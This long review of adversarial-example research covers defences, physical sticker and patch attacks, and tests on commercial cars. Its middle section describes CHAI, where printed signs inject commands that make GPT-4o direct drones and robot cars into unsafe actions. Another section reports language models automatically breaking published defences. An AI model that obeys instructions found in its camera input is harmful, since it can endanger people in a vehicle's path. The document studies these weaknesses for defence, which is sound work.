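Attackers can't inspect the networks inside many products, so the threat to those products depends on whether an attack prepared on one network works on another. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that attacks transfer because any change pointing roughly along the gradient works if it is large enough, and because networks trained for the same task end up with similar weights. They trained twelve networks on handwritten digits, each from a different random start, and combined their answers. The combined system misclassified 91.1% of the pictures when the attack was designed against all twelve networks, and still misclassified 87.9% when it was designed against only one.

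Those networks had the same design and training data. Transfer varied more between different kinds of classifier. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% when the deep network was compared with a classifier that responds only near particular points and so behaves much less linearly.

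Ilyas and colleagues argue that attacks transfer between networks because the fragile features belong to the data, so separate networks learn the same ones. They trained five network designs on mislabelled pictures made with a common network, ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by attacks made on ResNet-50. Shared features would produce this pattern, though five designs is a small sample.

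Both explanations imply that products built from the same public networks and datasets will share weaknesses. Many phone apps are built this way, and Huang and colleagues found that attacks developed on the public network an app was built from worked against the app about three times as often as attacks developed on a random public network. Keeping a product's weights secret therefore protects a manufacturer less than it might expect, and a customer who switches supplier may get a product with much the same weakness.

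Still, a substitute is a poor replacement for the real network, and Zhou and colleagues succeeded with theirs only about 10% of the time. That rate may be enough for a fraudster who can retry a liveness check in private, but probably not for a burglar in front of a camera. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the transfer of attacks between network designs, between tasks and between training datasets. An attacker targeting a car whose maker collected its own data may need all three, so a high success rate between two networks trained on the same public pictures is a poor guide to his chances.

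### Adversarial training and certified defences

In adversarial training, the most successful general defence, the developer looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ],

where f is the network with weights θ, y is the correct label of x, L measures how wrong the network's answer is, and the average runs over the training pictures. The inner maximum is the attacker's best move against the current weights. The outer minimum is the developer's reply, which adjusts the weights to do as well as possible against that move.

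Against a linear classifier, the attacker's best change reduces the correct answer's lead by ε × Σ|wᵢ|, where ε is the most any pixel may change and wᵢ are the classifier's weights. Training against this attack favours weights whose total size is small compared with the lead. For a deep network, nobody can find the attacker's best change exactly, so developers approximate it. They start from a small random change, take a short step in the direction that most increases the error, cut back any pixel that has moved by more than ε, and repeat. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) took ten such steps of 2/255 each. They estimated that each training step with this common method takes about nine times as much computation as in ordinary training.

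In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits altered by their one-step attack, which cut its error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size instead left error rates of 86% to 90%. But they measured the improvement with the same attack they had trained against, so the 17.9% is not a measure of how the network would do against a stronger one.

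Certified defences rely on a proof that no attack exists within some limit, rather than on a search for attacks. The best-known method is randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes the most common label. A small change to the picture can change only a limited number of votes, so a large enough majority guarantees that the label stays the same. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ and the winning label gets a share q of the votes, no change shorter than σ × Φ⁻¹(q) can alter the outcome. Length here means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

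With σ = 0.5 and q = 0.9, the guaranteed length is about 0.64. A change of 8/255 to every number in a CIFAR-10 picture has a length of about 1.74, so the guarantee does not cover it. The method also has to run the network many times for each picture, and the guarantee holds only with high probability because the method estimates q from a sample of votes. A certificate is still much better evidence than a failed attack, but it covers a smaller range of changes.

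### Defences that did not survive

Many other defences try to detect and reject altered pictures, or to clean the picture before the network processes it. For example, a developer might round every pixel to one of a few levels. The network's score then changes only when a pixel moves from one level to another, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives a standard attack no direction to follow. Biggio and colleagues had met a similar obstacle in 2013. The adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker can find them by treating the rounding step as smooth when computing the gradient. Researchers call an attack that takes account of the defence an adaptive attack.

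Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, describes two rounds of attacks on published defences. In 2018 he, Athalye and Wagner studied the defences presented at that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The vast majority made networks harder to attack with standard tools but no more robust, and slightly modified tools defeated them. He then helped write *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a detailed guide to testing defences. A year later he, Tramèr, Brendel and Mądry chose thirteen newer defences and broke them all.

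Ten of the thirteen papers included an adaptive attack of their own, which was an improvement. But the attacks were too weak, and the defences mostly failed for the same reason as in 2018, even though their designers had argued at length that they had avoided it. Carlini blames the difficulty of testing, a shortage of expert reviewers and the incentives of authors, since a researcher who spends six months on a defence and then breaks it has nothing to publish.

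The attackers chose the thirteen defences because they looked interesting, not at random, so the results cannot show what share of all published defences fail. The individual results are still hard to dispute, since anyone can run the altered pictures through the defended networks and count the errors. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers had broken more than thirty peer-reviewed defences by 2025. This supports the claim that the weakness is hard to remove, and it makes the number of defence papers a bad measure of progress.

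### How robust the best networks are

Researchers measure progress by robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a network still classifies correctly under attack. Nobody can test every permitted change to a picture, so the public leaderboard RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. RobustBench's organisers restrict which defences may enter, to keep out those that make gradient-based attacks fail without making the network more robust. Salvatore and colleagues point out that any such measurement is an upper limit on the network's true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack may be found later.

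The highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 is 74%, which Bartoldson and colleagues reached in 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed their network first in June 2026. The previous leader, from 2023, had a robust accuracy of 71.07% and an ordinary accuracy of 93.27%, according to a copy of the leaderboard in *Initial Query*, a page on Carlini's website. By comparison, the best ordinary network in *VanillaBench* (2026) classifies 99.44% of unaltered pictures correctly. An ordinary network that Salvatore and colleagues tested classified 94.78% correctly without an attack and none under attack.

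Adversarial training reduces the failure rate under attack from almost 100% to about 25%, but it also lowers ordinary accuracy by about six points. Differences in network design could explain some of that loss, but *VanillaBench* still found a substantial loss when it compared robust and ordinary networks of the same architecture. The loss depends on the threat model. When the total length of the change is limited to 0.5, some robust networks match or beat the ordinary one on unaltered pictures.

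These figures allow a more realistic version of the break-even rule of Raff and colleagues, which assumes that a robust network is as accurate under attack as without it. Let z be the ordinary accuracy that the robust network gives up and r its accuracy under attack. Suppose the ordinary network gets every attacked picture wrong. If all errors are equally serious, the two networks break even when a share p = z / (z + r) of the pictures is under attack. With z = 6.17 points and r = 71.07%, that is about 8%. If an error caused by an attack does a hundred times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about one picture in 1,150. CIFAR-10 is a research benchmark, so a bank or a carmaker would need its own figures, but a firm that faces very few attacks could reasonably decline to use such a robust network.

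Larger size alone is unlikely to make networks reliable under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues trained many networks of different sizes and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off at about 90% robust accuracy, meaning accuracy on images altered to fool the network. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. Their own record-setting network was trained on 300 million synthetic pictures.

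In a small test, human volunteers scored only about 90% on the attacked pictures. In the other tenth, the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. If that estimate is right, the best network is 26 points short of a perfect score but only about 16 points short of human performance, and some of the errors on the leaderboard are due to a flaw in the test. The estimate is rough because there were few volunteers.

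Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, nevertheless describe even this "toy" problem as largely unsolved. They worry more about research on language models, now the field's main interest. With pictures, researchers could at least agree on what counted as an error and how much the attacker could change. With a language model, the attacker can write anything, the harm in an answer is a matter of judgement, and human experts still find better attacks than automatic search does. Newer models may be harder to attack on average, as their developers report, but Rando and colleagues argue that resistance to the best attack has barely improved. They recommend that researchers who want scientific progress work on narrower, well-defined problems. Carlini and Tramèr, who helped break the earlier defences, also co-wrote this paper, so its judgement is not independent of that work.

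### Breaking defences automatically

Defeating an unfamiliar defence has so far required an expert. *AutoAdvExBench* tests whether a language model can do it instead. Carlini and colleagues searched more than 600,000 papers, kept 211 distinct defences with public code, and managed to run 51 implementations. They added 24 defences from a teaching course, rewritten to be easy to analyse. A language model had to run each defence, find a usable gradient, try a one-step attack and extend it to many steps. It succeeded if it cut the network's accuracy to less than half.

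Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, broke 18 of the 24 teaching examples, or 75%. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best result on the real code, breaking 11 of 51 defences, or about 21%. The attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model, so even a modest success rate could be useful to an attacker.

The failed attacks are weak evidence that the defences work, because the main bottleneck was programming. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 31 of the 51 programs to run in the required form and found usable gradients for 22. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an early version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in it. Language models have become much better at programming since early 2025, so an agent in late 2026 could probably score well above 21%. The successful attacks should also be treated with some caution,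 because Carlini and colleagues may have run certain defences with poor settings. They do not claim to have broken any defence conclusively.

### What the digital setting leaves out

In all these experiments, the attacker edits the file that enters the network. An attacker without access to the files in a car or doorbell can change only what is in front of its camera. Guo and colleagues list obstacles to making such a change work, including varied lighting and viewing angles and the limits of a printer. The laboratory attacker also computes a separate δ for each picture. On the road, a stop sign grows and turns in the camera's view as the car approaches, so one fixed sticker has to work in many frames that the attacker has never seen.

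In other ways, a laboratory attacker has less freedom than a real one. In tests at ε = 8/255, the attacker can change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its full range. A sticker covering part of a sign can turn white paint black, which is a change many times larger, so robust accuracy in these tests does not measure resistance to stickers. Rando and colleagues therefore treat resistance to small changes as necessary for security but not sufficient, while critics dispute whether such changes are a realistic threat at all.

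The score also measures only whether the network labels each picture correctly, so a robust accuracy of 74% does not mean that an attack on a product would succeed 26% of the time. CIFAR-10 pictures are 32 pixels wide and show one object each, and the test counts all errors equally. A car combines many frames, and sometimes a map, before it acts on a sign, and a bank can ask for a second document.

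## Physical experiments on researchers' own models

In a physical attack, the attacker changes objects, light or sound in the world rather than editing the digital input directly. In most of these experiments, the researchers attacked networks they had trained or downloaded themselves, so they knew far more about the target than a stranger would know about the network in a passing car. The results are therefore better evidence of what a well-informed attacker can do than of what ordinary criminals can.

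### What a printed pattern has to survive

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues printed altered pictures, photographed the prints with a phone, and found that a classifier still got many of them wrong. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) credits them with the first real-world demonstration of such an attack. However, the phone was pointed straight at a sheet of paper, unlike the camera of a moving car.

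A sign's width in the picture is f × w / Z pixels, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels, w is the sign's real width and Z is its distance. If f is 1,000, a stop sign 75 centimetres wide covers 75 pixels at 10 metres and 15 pixels at 50 metres. A sticker 5 centimetres wide covers 5 pixels at 10 metres and only 1 at 50 metres. Fine detail that fools the network close up is lost at 50 metres, so a pattern that has to work throughout the approach needs large, coarse shapes.

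A flat pattern looks squashed from the side. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation*, report that flat patches used to attack networks that judge distance from one camera affect only a small area and fail from various viewpoints. The researchers covered a whole vehicle with a pattern instead. Sunlight and shadow change the pattern's colours, and a printer cannot reproduce every colour a computer can calculate.

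An attacker can deal with much of this by designing the pattern for many views at once. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues set out the method in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) and called it Expectation Over Transformation. The attacker looks for the change δ that solves

max over δ of the average over t of log P(target | t(x + δ)),

where x is the original picture or surface, t is a randomly chosen transformation, such as a rotation, a change of size or a change of brightness, and P is the probability that the network gives to the label the attacker wants. A limit on the size of δ usually applies as well.

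The computer picks a few random transformations, applies each to the current pattern, and calculates the gradient for each view. It averages the gradients, adjusts the pattern slightly in the direction that works best on average, and repeats with new transformations. For a solid object, each transformation includes rendering it in 3D from a random viewpoint. The method's best-known product is a 3D-printed turtle. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a classifier classified it as a rifle in most cases, even from different angles.

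The method has two limits that matter for cars. It prepares the pattern only for the kinds of view that the attacker simulated. Because it maximises an average over those views, a pattern can also score well overall but fail throughout one part of the car's approach, perhaps the last ten metres.

### Spectacle frames and stop signs

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues had already tackled some of these problems in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016). They wanted to deceive a face recognition network with something that didn't look like a disguise, so they confined the pattern to the frames of glasses. They designed the frames to work on several photographs of the wearer, and favoured smooth patterns and colours that a printer could reproduce. The printed frames let a wearer avoid recognition or pass as a specific other person.

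The people, spectacles and camera in this experiment were real, but the researchers attacked their own face recognition networks, whose weights they knew. A fraudster who had extracted the network from a phone app would also know its weights, but most people trying to get past a building's camera would not.

Next, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign so that a classifier would label it a speed limit sign. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), which appeared at a conference in 2018, reports that the classifier gave this label in 100% of the laboratory images and 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving vehicle.

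A real car carried the camera in this test, but the network did not control the car. Nobody measured whether a car using the network would have driven through the junction. The network was also a classifier, not a detector.

### The dispute of 2017

The stop sign experiment appeared during a debate over whether physical attacks threatened cars at all. In July 2017, Jiajun Lu and colleagues at the University of Illinois published *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. They pointed out that earlier experiments had not accounted for the many distances and angles from which a moving camera sees an object. When they photographed altered pictures from a range of positions, the network read most of the photographs correctly. They suggested that a car would misread an altered stop sign only within a narrow range of distances and would read it correctly in other frames.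 They argued that adversarial examples might have little practical importance if nobody could make a pattern that worked under most viewing conditions.

Athalye's and Eykholt's groups soon showed that such patterns existed for classifiers. Lu and colleagues replied in October 2017 with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. Using data shared by Eykholt's group, they ran two widely used detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the stickered signs, and neither was fooled.

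They had a plausible explanation. In Eykholt's experiment, the researchers cut the sign out of each frame and resized it before the classifier saw it, which removed much of the variation in distance and angle. A detector has to find the sign in the full frame. It examines many overlapping boxes, none of which fits the sign exactly, so an attack has to survive small shifts and stretches in how the sign is framed, as well as changes in viewing conditions such as distance and angle.

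Two months later, the same researchers undermined their own case with *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). Their examples fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN, and some also worked as physical objects. The changes had to be large and conspicuous, but few attackers on a road would need to hide them.

In 2018 Eykholt's group, with Song as first author, answered the objection about detectors in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. The group tried a hiding attack, which makes a detector miss a real object. In the laboratory, the YOLO detector missed the altered stop signs in over 85% of video frames. Outdoors, it missed a sign covered with a printed poster in 72.5% of frames and a sign with stickers in 63.5%. The group also tried an appearing attack, in which stickers made the detector report objects that were not there.

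Hiding a person from a detector is harder than attacking a stop sign, because people vary in shape, clothing and posture, while stop signs all look much the same. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé attempted it in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019). They designed an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that causes errors when it appears in a camera's view, by adjusting the pattern to lower the score that the YOLO detector gives to the presence of an object. They simulated changes in the patch's size, angle and brightness over photographs of many people. Someone holding the printed patch in front of his body could go undetected while the people beside him were still detected.

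*Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) confirms that the printed patch hid people from YOLO. The survey also describes a patch by Liu and colleagues that cut YOLO's average precision from 65.70% to 0.02%. Average precision is a combined measure of how many objects a detector finds and how many of its detections are correct. Liu's team pasted its patch into digital images, so this figure doesn't show how well a printed patch works. Thys and colleagues filmed real people with an ordinary camera, but they too ran a detector they had chosen themselves, not a commercial surveillance system.

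Lu and colleagues were right that patterns made for one view often fail in others, and that success against a classifier does not guarantee success against a detector. They were wrong to doubt that anyone could make a pattern that worked across many views. Such patterns showed that physical attacks on detectors are possible, but not whether a car would behave dangerously, because a detector that misses a sign in 63.5% of frames still finds it in the other 36.5%.

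### Signs that give orders

A vision-language model takes images and text together and answers in text or actions. Unlike ordinary detectors, it can read, so an attacker can give it written instructions. This is a form of prompt injection, which means placing text where a language-based system will read it and follow it as an instruction.

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, studied printed signs with commands for drones and cars. They assume an attacker who cannot see the model's weights but knows the operator's instructions to the model and can send it pictures and read its answers. A language model proposes short phrases, the researchers test each one on a set of pictures, and the language model uses the results to propose better phrases. A separate search then chooses the phrase and colours that work on the most pictures.

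The sign's wording mattered more than its appearance. In a simulated emergency landing, OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o chose the wrong roof 6.3% of the time when the researchers optimised only the sign's appearance, 25.5% when they optimised only the wording, and 72.75% when they optimised both.

In the same task, signs that the researchers optimised for a single picture worked 84.35% of the time on that picture but only 48.44% of the time on new ones. A sign designed for several pictures worked 72.75% of the time on those pictures and 71.38% on new ones. An attacker rarely knows exactly where the camera will be, so he should design for several views, even though the sign will work less often on the pictures he prepared for.

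The driving test used DriveLM, a research system that asks a vision-language model a series of questions about street photographs before choosing an action. Burbano and colleagues asked GPT-4o DriveLM's questions and added the signs to the photographs digitally. GPT-4o gave the attacker's chosen command 81.8% of the time. On new photographs the rate was 81.9%, compared with 2.1% without a sign.

InternVL, a smaller model with public weights, followed the sign's command less often. On the new photographs, it gave the attacker's command 51% of the time with the sign and 33% of the time without it, so the sign raised the rate by only 18 percentage points. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was easier to fool because it is better at reading text. If so, more capable models could be more vulnerable, unless their developers train them to ignore such instructions. The experiments cannot show whether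 better reading or such training has the stronger effect in the models of 2026.

The paper's results table gives the 72.75% success rate quoted above for the landing task, but its introduction gives 68.1%, the figure repeated in The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*. Both figures refer to GPT-4o's choices in computer-generated pictures of two roofs, one of them crowded with people. In a separate test, a simulated drone flew the whole approach and used the model to choose between a clear roof and one covered in debris. Without an attack, it landed on the clear roof every time. When the debris-covered roof had a sign reading "Safe to land", the drone landed there in 92% of runs.

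The physical test used a small robot car with a camera, not the self-driving car mentioned in The Decoder's headline. The researchers placed a second robot in the car's path and put a printed sign with an instruction to proceed either on that robot or beside it. GPT-4o's output was to proceed in 87.8% of cases with the sign on the second robot, 92.5% with the sign beside it, and 4.3% without a sign. One response included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but then cited the sign as evidence that it was safe.

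The success rates count commands that the model gave in response to photographs from the robot's camera, not collisions. The photographs covered different positions and lighting, which is a real advance on adding signs digitally, but the study's datasets held only a little over a hundred pictures in total. The study is strong evidence that a model which reads signs can mistake an attacker's text for an instruction, but weak evidence about cars on the road, because their makers may not let a general-purpose model control the brakes.

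Burbano and colleagues also tried an ordinary adversarial patch on the landing task. A patch covering 5.5% of the picture raised the error rate from 0% to 10%, and one covering 64% raised it only to 40%. They tested the patches on a different model, LLaVA, so the comparison with the text signs is not exact, but it suggests that defences designed for patches may miss the more serious weakness in such systems.

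### Attacks on depth and on the sensor

Cars also need to estimate how far away objects are, and some cars and robots do this with two cameras side by side. Each object appears at slightly different positions in the two pictures, and the difference d, in pixels, gives the object's distance as Z = f × B / d, where f is the focal length in pixels and B is the gap between the cameras. With f = 1,000 and B = 20 centimetres, a difference of 10 pixels means the object is 20 metres away.

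The method relies on matching each point in one picture with the same point in the other. If the object is covered in identical stripes, many points look alike. If the stripes in this example repeat every 5 pixels, a match that is off by one stripe gives a difference of 5 or 15 pixels instead of 10, and the object seems to be 40 or about 13 metres away.

University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes an attack that makes a system misjudge distance. Sara Rampazzi's group worked with two universities in Japan and found that several sensors, conventional matching programs and neural networks were vulnerable. They used simulations and a real vehicle at UF's closed test site. In a driving scenario, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and the system judged part of that vehicle to be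 closer than it was. The error was large enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking.

The announcement, published in September 2026, shows that the attack can work but gives no success rates. Rampazzi points out that fences and other objects with repeated patterns can cause the same error with no attacker present. Manufacturers would therefore have a reason to fix it even if attacks were rare. Her group changed the conventional programs to recognise repeated patterns and avoid false matches, and modified the neural networks to respond differently to such patterns. Because conventional programs fail too, the weakness seems to come mainly from matching repeated patterns rather than from anything specific to neural networks.

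In *DepthVanish*, Xing, Cao and colleagues also found that repeated textures that mislead depth estimation in digital images perform poorly as printed patches. The printed patches worked well only after the researchers left regular gaps between the repeats, which produced stripes.

Other attackers tamper with the sensor itself. The dotted sticker in *Adversarial camera stickers* goes on the camera, so the attacker does not have to alter every object he wants the network to misread. In August 2026, Calipari, Kühr and colleagues from the Technical University of Munich presented perspective-shift attacks at VehicleSec, a symposium on vehicle security. The attacker places a particular tape over the sensor (Laskov, 2026, *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*). These attacks affect both cameras and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light.

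Laskov's short account gives no success rate and does not identify the test platform. The attack requires physical access to the sensors, which he notes are on the outside of the car, and owners seldom check them for tape. Routine inspections would make the attack harder on a driverless taxi. An attacker who can reach a sensor could also cover it with paint or mud, so tape is more dangerous only if the car detects that a painted sensor is blocked but accepts readings from a taped one.

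### From the network's error to the vehicle's behaviour

Most of these experiments measured model-level success, an error in the network's output. A passenger's safety depends on whether an attack achieves system-level success, an error in what the whole vehicle does. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) reviewed attacks and defences for driving systems in *On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* and identified six major research gaps. They considered the lack of system-level evaluation the most critical gap in method, and built an open platform called PASS for testing attacks on a complete simulated driving system.

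A rough calculation shows why the two levels can differ. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour needs about 12 metres to brake hard to a stop, so it must recognise a stop sign from at least that far away. If the sign is first readable at 50 metres, a camera running at 30 frames a second takes about 80 frames before the car is 12 metres away. Suppose that stickers fool the network in 85% of frames, close to Eykholt's drive-by result, that the network reads the sign correctly in the rest, and that the car brakes after three correct readings in a row.

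If errors in different frames were independent, the car would get three correct readings in a row on about one approach in five, and the attack would succeed on the rest. But neighbouring frames look alike, so correct readings tend to cluster. If all twelve correct readings came in one stretch, the car would recognise the sign on every approach. With the same 85% error rate, the attack could therefore usually work or never work, depending on when the errors occur and how the car combines its readings.

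In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Wang, Luo and colleagues ran three published attacks for hiding stop signs against four detectors in a simulator and checked whether the car broke a traffic rule. None of the attacks made it do so. The attacks had been designed with sign sizes that did not match those a car's camera would record as the car approached, and they did not account for the car's speed and braking.

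When Wang, Luo and colleagues redesigned the attacks to account for both, the rate of traffic violations rose by around 70%. Their study supports the critics only partly, because it shows that high error rates in earlier papers were poor evidence of danger to traffic, but also that an attacker who understands the vehicle can be much more effective. Some of the same researchers worked on Shen's review, and their results came from simulation, so an independent test with a real car would be useful.

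Tracking, in which software follows each object from frame to frame, can fill in a detection that the network misses. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) found that tracking makes attacks harder but that carefully designed adversarial examples still succeed. Other parts of the vehicle can also make an error worse. If a car repeatedly places a neighbouring car slightly too far to the left, each error may be too small to count as a detection failure, but the planning software may brake or swerve in response.

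The experiments differ greatly in how close they came to measuring a vehicle's behaviour:

| Experiment | Setting | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| Sharif and colleagues, spectacle frames | Real people in front of a camera | The face recognition network's answer |
| Eykholt and colleagues, stop sign stickers | Real sign, in a laboratory and filmed from a real moving vehicle | The classifier's label in each image or frame |
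| Thys and colleagues, patch for hiding people | Real people in front of a camera | The detector's output |
| Burbano and colleagues, driving | Street photographs with digitally added signs | The model's command |
| Burbano and colleagues, full landing | Drone simulator | The roof on which the drone landed |
| Burbano and colleagues, printed signs | Small robot car | The model's command for each photograph |
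| University of Florida, repeated patterns | Simulations and a real vehicle on a test site | The estimated distance |
| Wang, Luo and colleagues, hidden stop signs | Driving simulator | Whether the car broke a traffic rule |

Only two of these tests measured how a whole vehicle behaved, and both ran in a simulator. The real vehicles in the table carried sensors or served as targets, and those tests measured what the software perceived. A 2026 review, *The Next Frontier in AV Security*, still lists limited real-world testing and short-term evaluation among the field's gaps. The review's demonstration, which combined infrared light with false lidar signals, was also a simulation.

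Crash tests with real cars are expensive and dangerous, so researchers use simulators, where they can repeat the same approach hundreds of times. However, a simulator's pictures are cleaner than those from a real camera. Universities also cannot easily obtain the complete software of a driverless taxi, so they usually test an open-source system, which may be easier to fool than a commercial one.

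For step 2 of the case for priority, the physical experiments are convincing evidence that attacks can cause models to make errors, but the evidence that these errors lead to harm is much weaker, especially for cars. Security cameras are a simpler case, because a burglar only needs the attack to keep the model from detecting him while he is in view.

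## Tests of products on sale

Researchers can rent a car, buy a security camera or talk to a smart speaker without asking the manufacturer, and then attack it much as an outsider would. They usually cannot see the neural network's weights or change the software around it, which makes the attack harder. But the results are more relevant to whether neural network security should be a priority, because a product includes whatever the manufacturer has added to catch the network's mistakes.

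### Stickers and tape against Teslas

In March 2019, Keen Security Lab, a research team at the Chinese company Tencent, reported attacks on a Tesla Model S running Autopilot, which steers the car within its lane while the driver supervises. The team had already broken into the car's computer, so it could feed pictures directly to the vision software and see the results. It first tried to stop the software detecting a real lane line, but this took changes so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them. It was much easier to make the software detect a line that wasn't there. When the team put three small stickers on the road at a junction, Autopilot detected them as a lane marking and steered towards the oncoming lane.

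The team also started the wipers in dry weather by showing the camera a picture on a screen, and used an ordinary software vulnerability to steer the car with a game controller. Tesla replied that it had fixed the vulnerability with updates in 2017 and 2018. It did not consider the stickers or the wipers a realistic concern, because a driver can take over at any time and should always be ready to. That answer is reasonable when the driver is watching the road, though he may have only a second or two to react at a junction. It would not apply to a driverless taxi, which has no driver to take over.

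In February 2020, the security company McAfee reported that its researchers had made two 2016 Teslas misread a speed limit sign with a strip of black electrical tape about two inches long. They stuck the tape on a 35 mph sign to lengthen the middle stroke of the 3, and the cars' Mobileye camera system read the sign as 85 mph. When the driver turned on cruise control in a mode that adopts the posted limit, the car began to accelerate towards 85 and the driver had to brake.

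McAfee had told both companies about the problem in autumn 2019, and reported that they were interested but had no current plans to fix the existing cars. Mobileye argued that the altered sign could mislead a person too, and that self-driving cars would use maps and other data as well as cameras. A 3 with a long middle stroke looks a little like an 8, but a human driver knows that 85 mph is far too high a limit for an ordinary street, and a simple check against a map would catch the same error.

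McAfee's attack failed on a newer Mobileye camera. Tesla had already stopped using Mobileye's system in its newer cars. Later in 2020, Tesla introduced sign reading with its own software, so McAfee's result is not evidence about those cars.

A successful attack on a product shows that one version made a particular mistake under particular conditions, which may justify a fix. It does not show whether other products share the weakness or how often the attack works, especially if the researchers do not report their failed attempts. A single failed attack is also weak evidence of safety, because a different pattern might have worked. To learn more, researchers have to try the same attacks on several products and record how often they work.

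### Four cars on a car park roof

Wang and colleagues, whose survey of manuals found sign recognition in most leading car brands, tested it in four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, which they borrowed or rented. They presented the study at the NDSS security conference in 2025. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they do not identify the cars, which they call C1 to C4, but they list five candidates: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. C1 recognises stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise speed limit signs, and C2 recognises both, which gives five pairs of car and sign type.

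Wang and colleagues used three published attacks that hide objects from a network: the stop sign stickers Eykholt's group made in 2018, and attacks published by Zhao's group in 2019 and Jia's group in 2022. Printed versions of all three had already worked on networks other than the ones they were designed for. None of the groups had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original researchers. On the research networks the attacks were designed for, the rebuilt versions succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time, compared with 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% in the original papers. Errors in rebuilding the attacks are therefore unlikely to explain failures on the cars.

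Wang and colleagues prepared each attack on two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. Five pairs of car and sign, three attacks and two detectors made 30 combinations, and they tested each three times. They drove at 5 mph on the roof of an empty car park on sunny afternoons, starting about 50 metres from the sign, farther away than the car normally detected it.

An attack succeeded if the dashboard did not show the sign when the driver needed it. A stop sign had to appear before the car reached it, and a speed limit as the car passed the sign, because the new limit applies only from there. Without an attack, the cars displayed every sign on every run.

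The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked all three times in the other two. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks in the original papers.

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Successful runs on the four cars |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt's group, 2018 | 18.9% | 3 of 30 |
| Zhao's group, 2019 | 46.1% | 3 of 30 |
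| Jia's group, 2022 | 89.8% | 0 of 30 |

Both successful combinations hid the stop sign from C2. Eykholt's attack worked when prepared on Faster R-CNN and Zhao's when prepared on YOLO v5, but each failed when prepared on the other model. Neither hid a speed limit sign from C2. Jia's attack had performed best in the laboratory and had once fooled an unidentified commercial car, but it failed on all four cars in this test.

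These attacks would work poorly for a vandal who wanted to hide a stop sign from all passing traffic, but much better for one targeting only C2. That vandal could rent a C2, print the six stop sign designs and find two that worked, without knowing anything about the car's neural network. Wang and colleagues took a little over two hours to test each car. They informed all four manufacturers of the results.

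Because each test was run only three times, a few of the 28 failures may be attacks that work sometimes. An attack that works half the time has a one in eight chance of failing three times in a row. Wang and colleagues explain that 30 runs of each test would have taken at least ten hours per car, and the daylight would have changed too much in that time for a fair comparison. Still, the overall difference from the original papers' results is far too large to be due to chance.

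The estimate of how widely the results apply is less convincing. Wang and colleagues say their tests represent at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts all sales of the five candidate brands, but the researchers tested only four brands, with one model from each. If Toyota is the untested brand, the share falls to about 19%, and even that assumes that all of a brand's cars use the same system.

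Wang and colleagues suggest that C2's stop sign recognition may have been so easy to fool because the manufacturer tuned it to avoid false alarms, or because cars get new networks long after researchers do. They acknowledge that these are guesses, since the software is closed. Maps did not help the other cars, because the signs on the roof were temporary and not on any map.

### A sign that the car remembers

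While looking for reasons for the low success rate, Wang and colleagues found that most of the cars kept signs in memory after the signs were gone. They parked each car, displayed a sign at the roadside for one or three seconds, and then removed it. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove the car past the place where the sign had stood. C2, C3 and C4 still had the sign in memory every time, while C1 never did.

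Ordinary tracking software usually discards an object within about three seconds of last detecting it. These cars kept both the sign and its position in memory until they had passed it, however long that took. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorization. The feature is useful to drivers because a lorry may block the view of a sign just before the car reaches it.

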